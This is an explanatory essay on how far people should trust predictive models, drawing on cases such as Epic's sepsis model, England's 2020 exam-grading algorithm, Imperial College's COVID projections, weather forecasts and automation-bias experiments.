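| Student | Test result | Tutor's forecast | Formula's forecast | Actual mark | Tutor's error | Formula's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 46 | 47 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 40 | 42 | 46 | 41 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 60 | 66 | 60 | 61 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 60 | 54 | 60 | 59 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 80 | 68 | 74 | 79 | 11 | 5 |
| F | 80 | 80 | 74 | 73 | 7 | 1 |
| **Average** | | | | | **5.3** | **2.3** |

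The formula keeps the tutor's general rule and removes the variation around it. It also keeps her misconception that each extra point on the test is worth 0.7 points, when in the real marks it was worth 0.8.

Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using only the patient's scores on a personality questionnaire. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, then compared the ratings and the formula's predictions with the patients' diagnoses. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist in 86% of cases. When he fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate 72% of the time.

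A formula also loses something, because an expert may notice a combination of facts that simple weights can't represent. Goldberg used an equation that sets this loss against the gain in consistency:

model's advantage = G × E × (1 − J) − C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − J²)

The advantage is the model's correlation with the truth minus the expert's. E is how well the best simple formula predicts the truth, J is how well the expert's formula predicts the expert's own judgements, and G is how closely the two formulas agree. C measures the expert's extra insight by how closely what the expert's formula misses in the judgements matches what the best formula misses in the truth.

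For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, E was 0.46, J was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Consistency therefore raised the model's accuracy by about 0.072 and the lost insight lowered it by about 0.045, so the model was more accurate than the psychologist by roughly 0.03. The psychologists had some insight that the formulas missed, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy by more than that insight raised it.

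This improvement is real but small. The average correlation with the diagnoses rose from 0.28 to 0.31, while averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings gave 0.35. A simple formula from earlier research on actual diagnoses reached 0.44. The worst psychologist's formula reached only 0.16, so a model's accuracy depends heavily on whom it copies. Averaging and modelling both remove random errors but not mistakes that all the experts share, so a hiring model that learns from prejudiced recruiters will apply their prejudice more consistently than they did.

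In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) questioned how much of this success was due to the experts, since his random weights could beat them too. His 1979 article, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, gives an example from university admissions. Equal weights on test scores, past grades and the selectivity of each applicant's college produced a correlation of 0.48 with later faculty ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgement. People had still chosen the three measures and decided that higher was better for each, so the formula came from people just as the committee's judgement did.

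### What a record adds

Someone who knows nothing else about a model can reasonably use its origin as a clue. How far a test should outweigh that clue depends on how many cases it covers. Imagine that an admirer of the builders expects their model to be right 80% of the time, and a sceptic expects 60%. Each holds this belief as firmly as if it came from 50 past cases. Both then see the same independent test and add its results to their 50 imaginary cases:

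| Independent test | Admirer's estimate | Sceptic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% |
| 20 cases, 15 right | 79% | 64% |
| 1,000 cases, 750 right | 75% | 74% |

After 20 cases they still disagree by 14 percentage points, but after 1,000 they disagree by only one. If the sceptic still refuses to use the model because of who built it, she needs a reason that the test couldn't have revealed. For example, the new cases may differ from those in the test, the builders may have changed the model since, or the test may have measured the wrong thing.

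The most useful test of a model is external validation, which uses data from a place or time that the builders didn't use. The test is better if the tester has nothing to gain from a good result. A sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records for many American hospitals, shows what can happen when hospitals adopt a model before anyone has tested it this way.

### The Epic sepsis model

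Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic released a model that gives each hospital patient a regularly updated sepsis score. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the company had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it when it underwent what researchers called its first independent validation.

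In its documents, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who gets sepsis higher than one who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had it.

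Epic may have reported its own results truthfully. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says the company's analysis wasn't wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and clinically unhelpful. Billing codes record the cases that staff recognised and charged for. The model also used antibiotic prescriptions as a predictor, and a doctor who prescribes antibiotics may already suspect an infection. A model can therefore score well on such a test without giving doctors new information.

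A model that performs poorly at one hospital may perform better at another, so a hospital needs a test on patients like its own. External tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and having several illnesses were more common.

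Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different kind of model that hospitals can adjust to their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. Epic's own tests of the new version had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the company's figures held up.

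Epic built both versions and had the same commercial interests each time, so a hospital that judged them by whether it trusted Epic would have accepted both or rejected both. Only testing could show that one was much better than the other. Yet in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, compared with 95 using the second.

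The second version still has serious weaknesses. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a threshold copied from another hospital could give staff far too many alerts or miss most of the cases. All four sites had first adjusted the model to local data, so the study can't show how well it works without that step.

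Even a careful independent test depends on human choices, such as how to define sepsis and which patients to count. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at another health system against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and sepsis was very rare among them. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who are harder to tell apart, the three figures fell to 0.69, 0.75 and 0.84. People could therefore choose an accurate figure that suits their view of the model, from 0.69 to 0.94.

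### What a good record can't settle

A model's record shows how well it predicts its target, but not whether the target is the right one or whether a hospital has put the threshold in the right place. The model in the Obermeyer study predicted costs well, for example, but that didn't show that cost was the right target. O'Neil's word "opinions" fits the choice of target and threshold well, because people with the same facts can disagree about them. It fits the weights in a formula less well, since anyone can compare the resulting predictions with what happened.

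People can therefore accept that a model is accurate and still object to how an institution uses it, as some did over England's exam grades in 2020. But they should object to the target or threshold itself rather than to the people who chose it, because fair-minded committees and greedy companies can both choose good or poor targets.

Who built a model also matters more when the model will never have much of a track record. In 2020, while governments were using models to justify drastic pandemic policies, Andrea Saltelli and 21 colleagues published a manifesto in *Nature* titled *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*. They asked modellers and the public to mind the assumptions, hubris, framing, consequences and unknowns of models. This means, for instance, showing how much the results change when the assumptions do, and admitting when nobody knows the answer.

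The manifesto calls for better use of models, so it would be wrong to cite it as a reason to ignore them. Its advice is most useful for a model of a new epidemic or of the economy in 2060, where there may be little to judge except the assumptions. A daily rain forecast with years of results to check needs much less scrutiny. A minister who rejects the epidemic model still has to decide whether to close schools, and deciding on instinct also involves a forecast, probably one whose assumptions are harder to inspect because nobody has written them down.

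### Questions to ask about the builders

Some facts about builders do help to predict whether a model will be accurate. Their politics or commercial interests may be a reason to look more closely, but these questions are more informative:

- **What did they measure, and whom does that measure miss?** Spending missed illnesses that went untreated, and billing codes missed sepsis that nobody recognised.
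- **Could the model be using what its users already know?** If antibiotics are among the inputs, a test should count only predictions made before a doctor acted.
- **How many versions and tests did they try before choosing the one they reported?** Someone who tries 20 and publishes the best will usually report a better result than the model can repeat. A plan published in advance makes this harder to do.
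- **Who has tested it elsewhere, and can outsiders do so without permission?** In Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, argues that Epic's models need more scrutiny because the company also controls the platform on which other developers' models run.
- **Is the model now in use the one that they tested?** A good result for Epic's second version is no comfort to a hospital that still runs the first.
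- **What did they do when somebody found a fault?** The maker of the cost model checked the criticism on its own data, confirmed it and began working on a new target. A company that does this can still make mistakes, but its users have better reason to expect that it will correct them.

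## Why do some public forecasts keep trust while others lose it?

People seem more willing to keep trusting a public forecast when they can check it often and when its mistakes don't seriously harm any one person. Daily weather forecasts meet both conditions. The exam grades that a statistical model produced for students in England in 2020 met neither, and the regulator withdrew them within a week. That year's epidemic projections had a more mixed reception, partly because many people took them for predictions of what would happen.

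### Why officials turn to numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995, reissued in 2020), the American historian Theodore Porter argues that officials adopt fixed quantitative rules when outsiders don't trust their discretion, whereas the usual explanation for the prestige of numbers in government is their earlier success in science. An engineer whose rivals suspect him of favouring his friends can't justify a bridge by citing thirty years of experience, as an engineer with secure authority could. He needs a calculation that strangers can follow, since it at least makes the decision look fair. Porter's main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which turned to ever more detailed cost-benefit analysis as railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its projects.

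Experts who still have authority tend to resist uniform rules of calculation. Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024) quotes Porter's account of nineteenth-century British actuaries, who told a parliamentary committee that a sound insurance company depends on judgement and discretion. They warned that if the state imposed such rules, it might get "uniform errors". Charles Ansell, who had testified to another committee a decade earlier, feared that the job of government actuary would go to a brilliant young mathematician with no practical experience.

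The actuaries were defending their own position, but they were right that a faulty rule makes the same mistake everywhere, whereas some of the separate mistakes made by thousands of experts cancel out. Porter (1996), in *Culture of Objectivity*, also accepts that unwritten knowledge works well in close-knit groups. Explicit, impersonal rules suit a larger public, whose members can't judge experts by knowing them personally.

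Some historians and sociologists who study how states use statistics object that a government can impose numbers because it is strong, so its use of a formula doesn't prove that anyone distrusted its officials. *The Politics of Large Numbers*, by Alain Desrosières, traces how statistics developed together with the modern state, which needed to count people and goods to govern them. Porter partly accepts this objection, writing on his university's page about his work, *Theodore Porter*, that quantification is always also a matter of administration, and hence of power.

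Porter's theory also explains only why officials adopt a rule. They may choose a formula because it protects them from accusations of favouritism, but it may still be inaccurate, or the public may reject it.

### Weather forecasts

A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Of the days given a 30% chance of rain, for example, about 30% should be wet. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that the rain probabilities in American government forecasts were very close to calibrated. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, because someone who gives the long-run average every day is calibrated too. A useful forecaster also has to identify the days when rain is more likely.

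Some broadcasters deliberately overstate small chances of rain. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reported that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it had historically rained only about 5% of the time. An unexpected downpour annoys people more than an unexpectedly dry afternoon, so broadcasters lose little goodwill by doing this. People can apparently keep trusting a biased forecast if its errors are the kind they mind least.

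Human forecasters usually edit the computer's output before it reaches the public. David Novak and colleagues (2014) compared two decades of forecasts from the American Weather Prediction Center with the raw output of the models its staff consulted. For heavy rain on the following day, the staff's forecasts scored 20–40% better than the main American models and 5–15% better than the leading European one, but they did not beat the best statistically corrected combination of many model runs. Some of the staff's advantage over any one model probably came from combining several models with the latest observations.

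The models themselves have changed since 2025. A traditional weather model uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will develop, while an AI model learns from decades of records how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI model into regular operation in February 2025, alongside its physical one. The American weather agency NOAA followed with three on 17 December, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026):

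- **AIGFS** produces a single forecast. NOAA's scientists made it by further training a Google DeepMind model, as Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, explain. It needs up to 99.7% less computing power than the traditional model and makes smaller errors in the long-range tracks of tropical storms.
- **AIGEFS** produces 31 forecasts, to show the range of possibilities.
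- **HGEFS** combines those AI forecasts with the forecasts of NOAA's physical model.

NOAA's early results for the second system are a little unclear. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* describes its skill as "comparable" to that of the traditional system, but insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that its skill extends 18 to 24 hours further ahead. The combined system consistently beat both the AI-only and the physics-only versions. These are the agency's own initial tests, so independent results over several seasons would be stronger evidence. Weather services can get such results quickly because they can test their forecasts every day.

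People who use weather forecasts also see the results every day, including the mistakes. In the 2015 experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues, seeing a model's mistakes turned people against it, but those participants saw about 15 forecasts and could then bet on their own judgement instead. Someone who has followed weather forecasts for years has seen thousands, and has no good way to predict next Thursday's weather alone. Most wrong weather forecasts also do little harm, such as leaving someone with a wet coat.

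### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual (2020), the exams regulator for England, told MPs afterwards that it had advised holding the exams with social distancing. The education secretary instead directed it to standardise teachers' assessments and to avoid excessive grade inflation.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* describes the method. For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved, and ranked the students from best to worst. Ofqual wanted the rankings because people are more accurate at comparing students than at estimating each one's future grade.

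The teachers' grades were generous. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. At A-level, the exams that decide most university places, using the teachers' grades unchanged would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% to 13.9% and the share of grades at B or above from 51.1% to 64.9%. Some schools were also more generous than others, which would have been unfair to students at the stricter ones.

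Ofqual therefore predicted how many students in each school should get each grade, using this formula:

predicted share = past share + match rate × (expected share this year − expected share in past years)

Ofqual's worked example is a school with 35 students taking a subject. The calculation for grade B or above goes as follows:

1. Over the previous three years, 42.7% of the school's students got at least a B.
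2. National records show how students with given results at 16 usually do at A-level. On that basis, 38.3% of the school's past students should have got at least a B, compared with 43.7% of this year's slightly stronger group.
3. Earlier results are available for 31 of the 35 students, so the match rate is 0.89. The predicted share is 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5%.
4. That share of 35 students is 16.6, which rounds to 17. The 17 students whom their teachers ranked highest get at least a B.

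The same steps set the other grades, and a final national adjustment changed the grades of some students who were close to a boundary. For a class of this size, the calculation used only the teachers' rankings, not the grades they submitted. The 35th student in the example is ungraded because the school's record implies that about one student will fail, and even an excellent group has someone in last place. A student's own results at 16 counted only towards the prediction for the whole group.

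This is close to the situation Porter describes. Ofqual couldn't rely on thousands of schools to use their discretion in the same way, so it replaced much of that discretion with a rule.

The rule was unreliable for small classes. If a school has taught Latin to three students a year, a single brilliant one can transform its record. Ofqual measured class size with a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either number is low:

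effective size = 1 / (0.5 / this year's students + 0.5 / past students)

Students received their teachers' grades if their school's effective size was below 5, and statistically predicted grades if it was above 15. In between, Ofqual mixed the two. A school with 8 students this year and 24 in the past records has an effective size of 12, so the teachers' grades get a weight of (15 − 12) / (15 − 5), or 0.3.

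Ofqual had a good statistical reason to treat small classes differently, but doing so let students in those classes benefit from their teachers' optimism. The prediction alone set the distribution of grades in 71% of the schools and colleges entering students for maths, but in only 2% of those for German. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools, which often have small classes, and by 0.3 points in sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual knew about this effect but couldn't fix it. It still thought standardised grades gave private schools less of an advantage overall.

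When students received their A-level results in August 2020, 39.1% of the grades, or about 281,000, were lower than their teachers had submitted. Of all grades, 35.6% were one grade lower, 3.3% were two lower and 0.2% were at least three lower. Only 2.2% were higher. After protests, Ofqual's chair announced on 17 August that each student would receive the teachers' grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher (Taylor, 2020, *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*).

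In Ofqual's tests on 2019 data, the model put over 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, excluding schools with fewer than ten students in the subject. Ofqual considered the model's accuracy broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking. But in making that comparison, Ofqual assumed that teachers would rank their students correctly, which nobody could check. A student can also lose a university place because of a one-grade error.

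Whatever the averages showed, a bright student at a school with poor past results could get too low a grade. Ofqual estimated that this problem affected about 0.2% of grades, couldn't identify in advance which ones needed changing, and relied on appeals to correct them. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* concludes that concern about such cases was predictable. The exam bodies had done little human checking of individual results, published the full details of their methods only on results day, and sought too little outside statistical advice.

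Ofqual found no evidence that the gaps between richer and poorer students had widened, but many people believed the model had penalised poorer students. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Securing public confidence in algorithms* quotes headlines such as "Futures sacrificed for the sake of statistics". According to BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support*, Ofqual later called it a "fundamental mistake" to think the public would accept grades produced this way.

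Taylor told MPs that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable. Ofqual designed the algorithm, so it has an interest in saying this. But the authorities in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also had to withdraw their own versions, which is fairly good evidence that the details of the English model weren't decisive. It doesn't show how people would have reacted to a very different method, because all four relied at least partly on schools' past results. In January 2021 the education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

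### The Imperial College epidemic model

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published Report 9, which set out how the COVID-19 epidemic might develop under different policies. Their model, CovidSim, simulates individual people who can infect one another at home, at school, at work and elsewhere. The results were projections, meaning estimates of what would happen if certain conditions held:

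| Condition | Projected outcome in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| No control measures, and people don't change their behaviour | about 510,000 deaths |
| Mitigation: isolate cases, quarantine their households and protect the over-70s | about 250,000 deaths |
| Suppression: add distancing for the whole population, and keep measures in place for as long as necessary | far fewer deaths, but a risk of a new wave whenever the measures end |

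The researchers called the first condition unlikely. The headline figure doesn't depend on very elaborate calculations. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others (a number called R0) and that 0.9% of infected people would die. If about four fifths of 65 million people catch such a virus and 0.9% of them die, there are roughly 470,000 deaths.

Britain went into lockdown a week later. Imperial had not yet released the code, which Ferguson described as thousands of undocumented lines that he had written more than 13 years earlier to model influenza. When a tidied version came out, software engineers criticised it as messy, hard to test, and able to give different answers when run twice with the same settings. Modellers deliberately include some randomness in such simulations and average over many runs. But a program that starts from the same random numbers should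 give the same answer, and if it doesn't, errors are harder to find.

Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge then reproduced the report's results with the new version of the code. CODECHECK (2020), a project that checks whether researchers' code produces their published results, issued a certificate on 29 May. The University of Cambridge notes that he did not review the epidemiology. His check countered the suspicion that Imperial's numbers came from bad programming, but a program can reproduce a result and still rest on wrong assumptions.

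In *The long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, Ackland, Rice and colleagues (2020) in Edinburgh reproduced the original results and found that the model would have forecast the following months well if Imperial had assumed a higher initial R0. Imperial College London described the model as having "produced good forecasts" in *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections*, which is more generous than that finding. Anyone who picks R0 after seeing the data has an advantage that Ferguson's team lacked in March. Critics of the code had focused mostly on the programming, but the choice of R0 turned out to matter a great deal.

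Many people repeated the projections without their conditions. On 25 March, Ferguson told MPs that with the lockdown in place, deaths might stay below 20,000. Some commentators took this as a retreat from 510,000, although the two figures described different policies. The lower figure deserved more criticism than it got, since more than 40,000 people in the UK had died by June. Even supporters of the model left out the conditions. A University of Cambridge department's note on Eglen's work describes CovidSim as "used to predict the number of deaths".

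Nobody can check the figure of 510,000 directly, because the government and the public did react. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm afterwards, and the number of deaths doesn't show whether it was one. The better test is to compare the outcome with the projection for the policy the government actually followed, as the Edinburgh team tried to do.

### What might explain the difference

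| | Weather forecasts | Exam grades | Imperial's projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do users learn the outcome? | Within days | Never, because nobody sat the exams | Over months, and only for the policy that was followed |
| Who bears the errors? | Many people, usually a little each | Individual students | The whole population, through deaths or restrictions |
| Does the forecast change the outcome? | It doesn't change the weather | The forecast became the grade | It was meant to |
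| Can people question the builders? | They can check past forecasts | Mostly after the results came out | Yes, but they saw the code only after lockdown began |

Frequent feedback helps the model builders as well as the users. A weather service that makes a mistake on Monday can study it on Tuesday, whereas Ofqual had only one attempt. The Office for Statistics Regulation lists the lack of a second attempt among the reasons the grading models were bound to run into difficulty. Feedback also shows people how large errors usually are, so they are less likely to mistake an ordinary one for a scandal.

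Exam results suggest that frequent feedback isn't the whole explanation. Even in a normal year, exam boards use statistical predictions to help set grade boundaries. Few people understand how this works, but the public generally accepts the results. In 2020, students lost the chance to influence their grades by sitting a paper, and Ofqual concluded that no system without that chance would keep public confidence.

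Being able to question the builders probably helps, but timing matters. The House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020) records more than a hundred questions to Ofqual's leaders on 2 September, two weeks after they had abandoned the grades. Imperial's critics also got the code only after the main decision. If outsiders had examined either model earlier, they might have found real faults, and they might also have prepared people for results that looked strange.

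The protests over the grades are also an imperfect measure of distrust. A student whose grade was lowered had a strong reason to object whether or not the model was accurate, and getting the higher of two grades instead could only help her. Weather forecasts don't give people a similar reason to object, because they don't decide who gets a university place.

Three cases can suggest causes but can't prove them. These three differ in stakes, politics and subject as well as in the four respects in the table, and all are well known partly because of how people reacted. Less famous forecasts may not fit the pattern. For example, a pension fund's estimate of how long its members will live takes decades to check and affects what people pay and receive, but it seldom leads to protests.

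## How can trust be matched to a model's accuracy?

People use a model best when they can tell which of its predictions are likely to be wrong. Few of the remedies researchers have tested help with this. Most make people follow the model more often or less often, whether or not it is right. Following it more often does help someone who keeps rejecting a good model.

### Performance, process and purpose

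Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on trust between people, within organisations and in machines. They concluded that people base trust on information about performance, process and purpose. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert could ask how often past alerts were right (performance), whether the model's method suits the patients on her ward (process), and what its designers built it to do (purpose).

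People also use what they know about a model's performance, its method or its makers' motives to guess at the others. Someone who has seen a model perform well may assume that its method is sound, and someone who dislikes a company's motives may expect its model to perform badly. Lee and See think that trust is fragile when it rests on only one kind of information. In research on relationships, for example, trust lasts better when people understand each other's motives than when they have only seen reliable behaviour. But lasting trust in a model can be a disadvantage. A hospital that feels sure of a company's good intentions may take longer to notice that the company's model has stopped working well.

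People can trust a system too little and reject it even though it could help them, as some paper-mill workers did with automatic controllers. They can also trust a system too much and rely on it when they shouldn't. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Trust can also be right on average but wrong in nearly every case. Suppose 95% of a weather model's forecasts for tomorrow are correct, but only 65% of those for next week are, and a user thinks every forecast has an 80% chance of being correct. If she sees equal numbers of each, her average estimate is correct, but she trusts tomorrow's forecasts too little and next week's too much. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has poor resolution, because it doesn't change when the model's accuracy does. Calibrated trust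 requires good resolution as well as the right average.

### Following a machine against the instruments

Automation bias is a common result of relying too much on a machine. People follow its wrong output, or miss what it failed to flag, even though they have contrary evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an early experiment on it in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes how 80 students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker.

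Half the students also had an automated aid that gave prompts on when to act and what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong and said that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid gave correct prompts for 88, no prompt for six and wrong instructions for the other six.

| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
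|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 (implied by the total) |
| **Total** | **100** | **88.7** | **83.7** |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't flag, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of its wrong prompts. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

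The aid still improved the total by five events, because it helped with routine events more than it harmed with the others. Whether this is a good trade depends on how serious each mistake is. One missed engine fire would outweigh five better responses to routine events.

The students who used the aid depended on it even though they underrated it. They thought on average that it caught 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%, so an inflated opinion of the aid does not explain these errors well. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map, which suggests that many had stopped checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, concludes that both experts and beginners monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick did here, and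 that simple practice does not fix this.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a simulator, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Before the flight, the researchers reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, but later wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

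Skitka also tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no clear difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Students with ordinary training obeyed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong prompts. Telling students that they must check every prompt reduced the average to 3.31, which was not a statistically clear improvement. Teaching them about automation bias and how to avoid it reduced the average to 2.59, or 43% of the wrong prompts, but had no clear effect on the events they missed.

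These experiments used simple alarms and instructions, and people may treat a modern forecasting system differently. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and noted that research on automation bias in workplaces with modern AI was still limited. But the difficulty is likely to remain, because a person who has to check every prediction saves little time by using the model.

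### How to measure appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance from earlier research: people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. To measure this for yes-or-no questions, researchers ask people for a first answer, show them the model's answer and let them change their minds. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two useful shares:

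- share of good switches = cases where a wrong user switches to a right model / all cases where the user is wrong at first and the model is right
- share of good refusals = cases where a right user resists a wrong model / all cases where the user is right at first and the model is wrong

A user with ideal reliance would score 100% on both measures. Someone who accepts every prediction scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignores the model scores the reverse.

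Suppose a user is right in 70 of 100 cases and a model in 80, and that their errors are independent:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User right** | 56 | 14 |
| **User wrong** | 24 | 6 |

With only two possible answers, user and model agree when both are right and when both are wrong. They disagree in the other 38 cases, and only there can the user gain or lose by switching. The number of correct final answers is

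56 + 24 × share of good switches + 14 × share of good refusals

| What the user does | Good switches | Good refusals | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0% | 100% | 70 |
| Switches in half of the disagreements, at random | 50% | 50% | 75 |
| Always switches | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Switches in 20 of the 24 and 4 of the 14 | 83% | 71% | 86 |

The last user switched to the model's answer in 24 of the 38 disagreements. Someone who switched in 24 of them at random would be right in only about 76 cases, although a researcher who counted switches would find both users equally reliant. The last user did better because she was right in 10 of the 14 disagreements where she kept her own answer. Both answers are wrong in six cases, so a user who chooses between them can be right in at most 94, and she was right in fewer than that.

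When a user and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and it is more likely to be the one that is more accurate on that kind of case. On average that is the model here, which is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63%. But if the model has only a 60% chance of being right in a particular case and the user still has a 70% chance, the model will be right in only 39% of such disagreements, so the user should keep her own answer. To choose well, she needs to know how accurate both she and the model are in the case at hand.

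The two shares are imperfect measures. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the user and the model agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the user would have relied on the model. The shares can also rest on very few cases. In an experiment with 20 questions and the accuracies above, each participant would be right and the model wrong on only about three questions.

Studies may also differ in what they count as over-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures it by how often people who disagree with the AI switch to its answer when that answer is wrong. If a question has more than two possible answers, this includes people who swap one wrong answer for another and are no worse off. Researchers can also record a sensible decision as over-reliance. Someone who follows a well-tested forecast with a 90% chance of being right has made a good choice, but the forecast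 will still be wrong one time in ten.

### Stating a model's accuracy or confidence

The simplest remedy is to tell people how often the model is right. Researchers, including Yin and others (2019), have found that people tend to trust a model more when they see a high accuracy figure. But an overall figure can't show people which predictions to doubt. A separate confidence score for each prediction could help them decide.

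In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches in a study of 272 people. Participants read facts about real Californians, such as their age, education and working hours, and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. They did ten practice cases and then 40 for a bonus, and learned the right answer after each one. The AI was right in 32 of the 40. One group worked without it. The other four saw its answer, and three of these each saw one more detail, which was either its overall accuracy, its confidence in that answer, or its accuracy for similar people.

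The table gives each group's average score. It also compares each group's odds of following the AI with those of the group that saw only the AI's answer. A value of 2 means the odds doubled, for instance from 4 to 1 (80% of cases) to 8 to 1 (89%).

| What participants saw | Score | Odds when the AI was right | Odds when it was wrong but looked reliable | Odds when it was wrong and looked doubtful |
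|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 (unclear) | 1.4 (unclear) |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Answer and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Telling people the AI's overall accuracy seems to have made them follow it a little more, whether it was right or wrong, though two of the three figures are too uncertain to confirm this. Their scores barely changed. Knowing the accuracy could still help someone who often rejects a good model. In the example with 100 cases, a user who learned that the model was more accurate than she was could follow it every time instead of switching at random, and would get five more answers right.

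Information about the particular case helped people follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong and looked doubtful. People who saw the AI's confidence scored 2.5 points more than they would have by always following it, a difference of about two standard errors. That is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that they improved on the AI. The comparison with people who worked alone is weaker, because the researchers recruited that group separately.

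But seeing the AI's confidence misled people when that confidence was misplaced. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI looked reliable in four of its eight mistakes. In those four cases, people who saw its confidence followed it more readily than people who saw only its answer. A confidence score is therefore most useful when the forecasts are calibrated, and a hospital or bank should check this on its own cases before it shows staff the scores.

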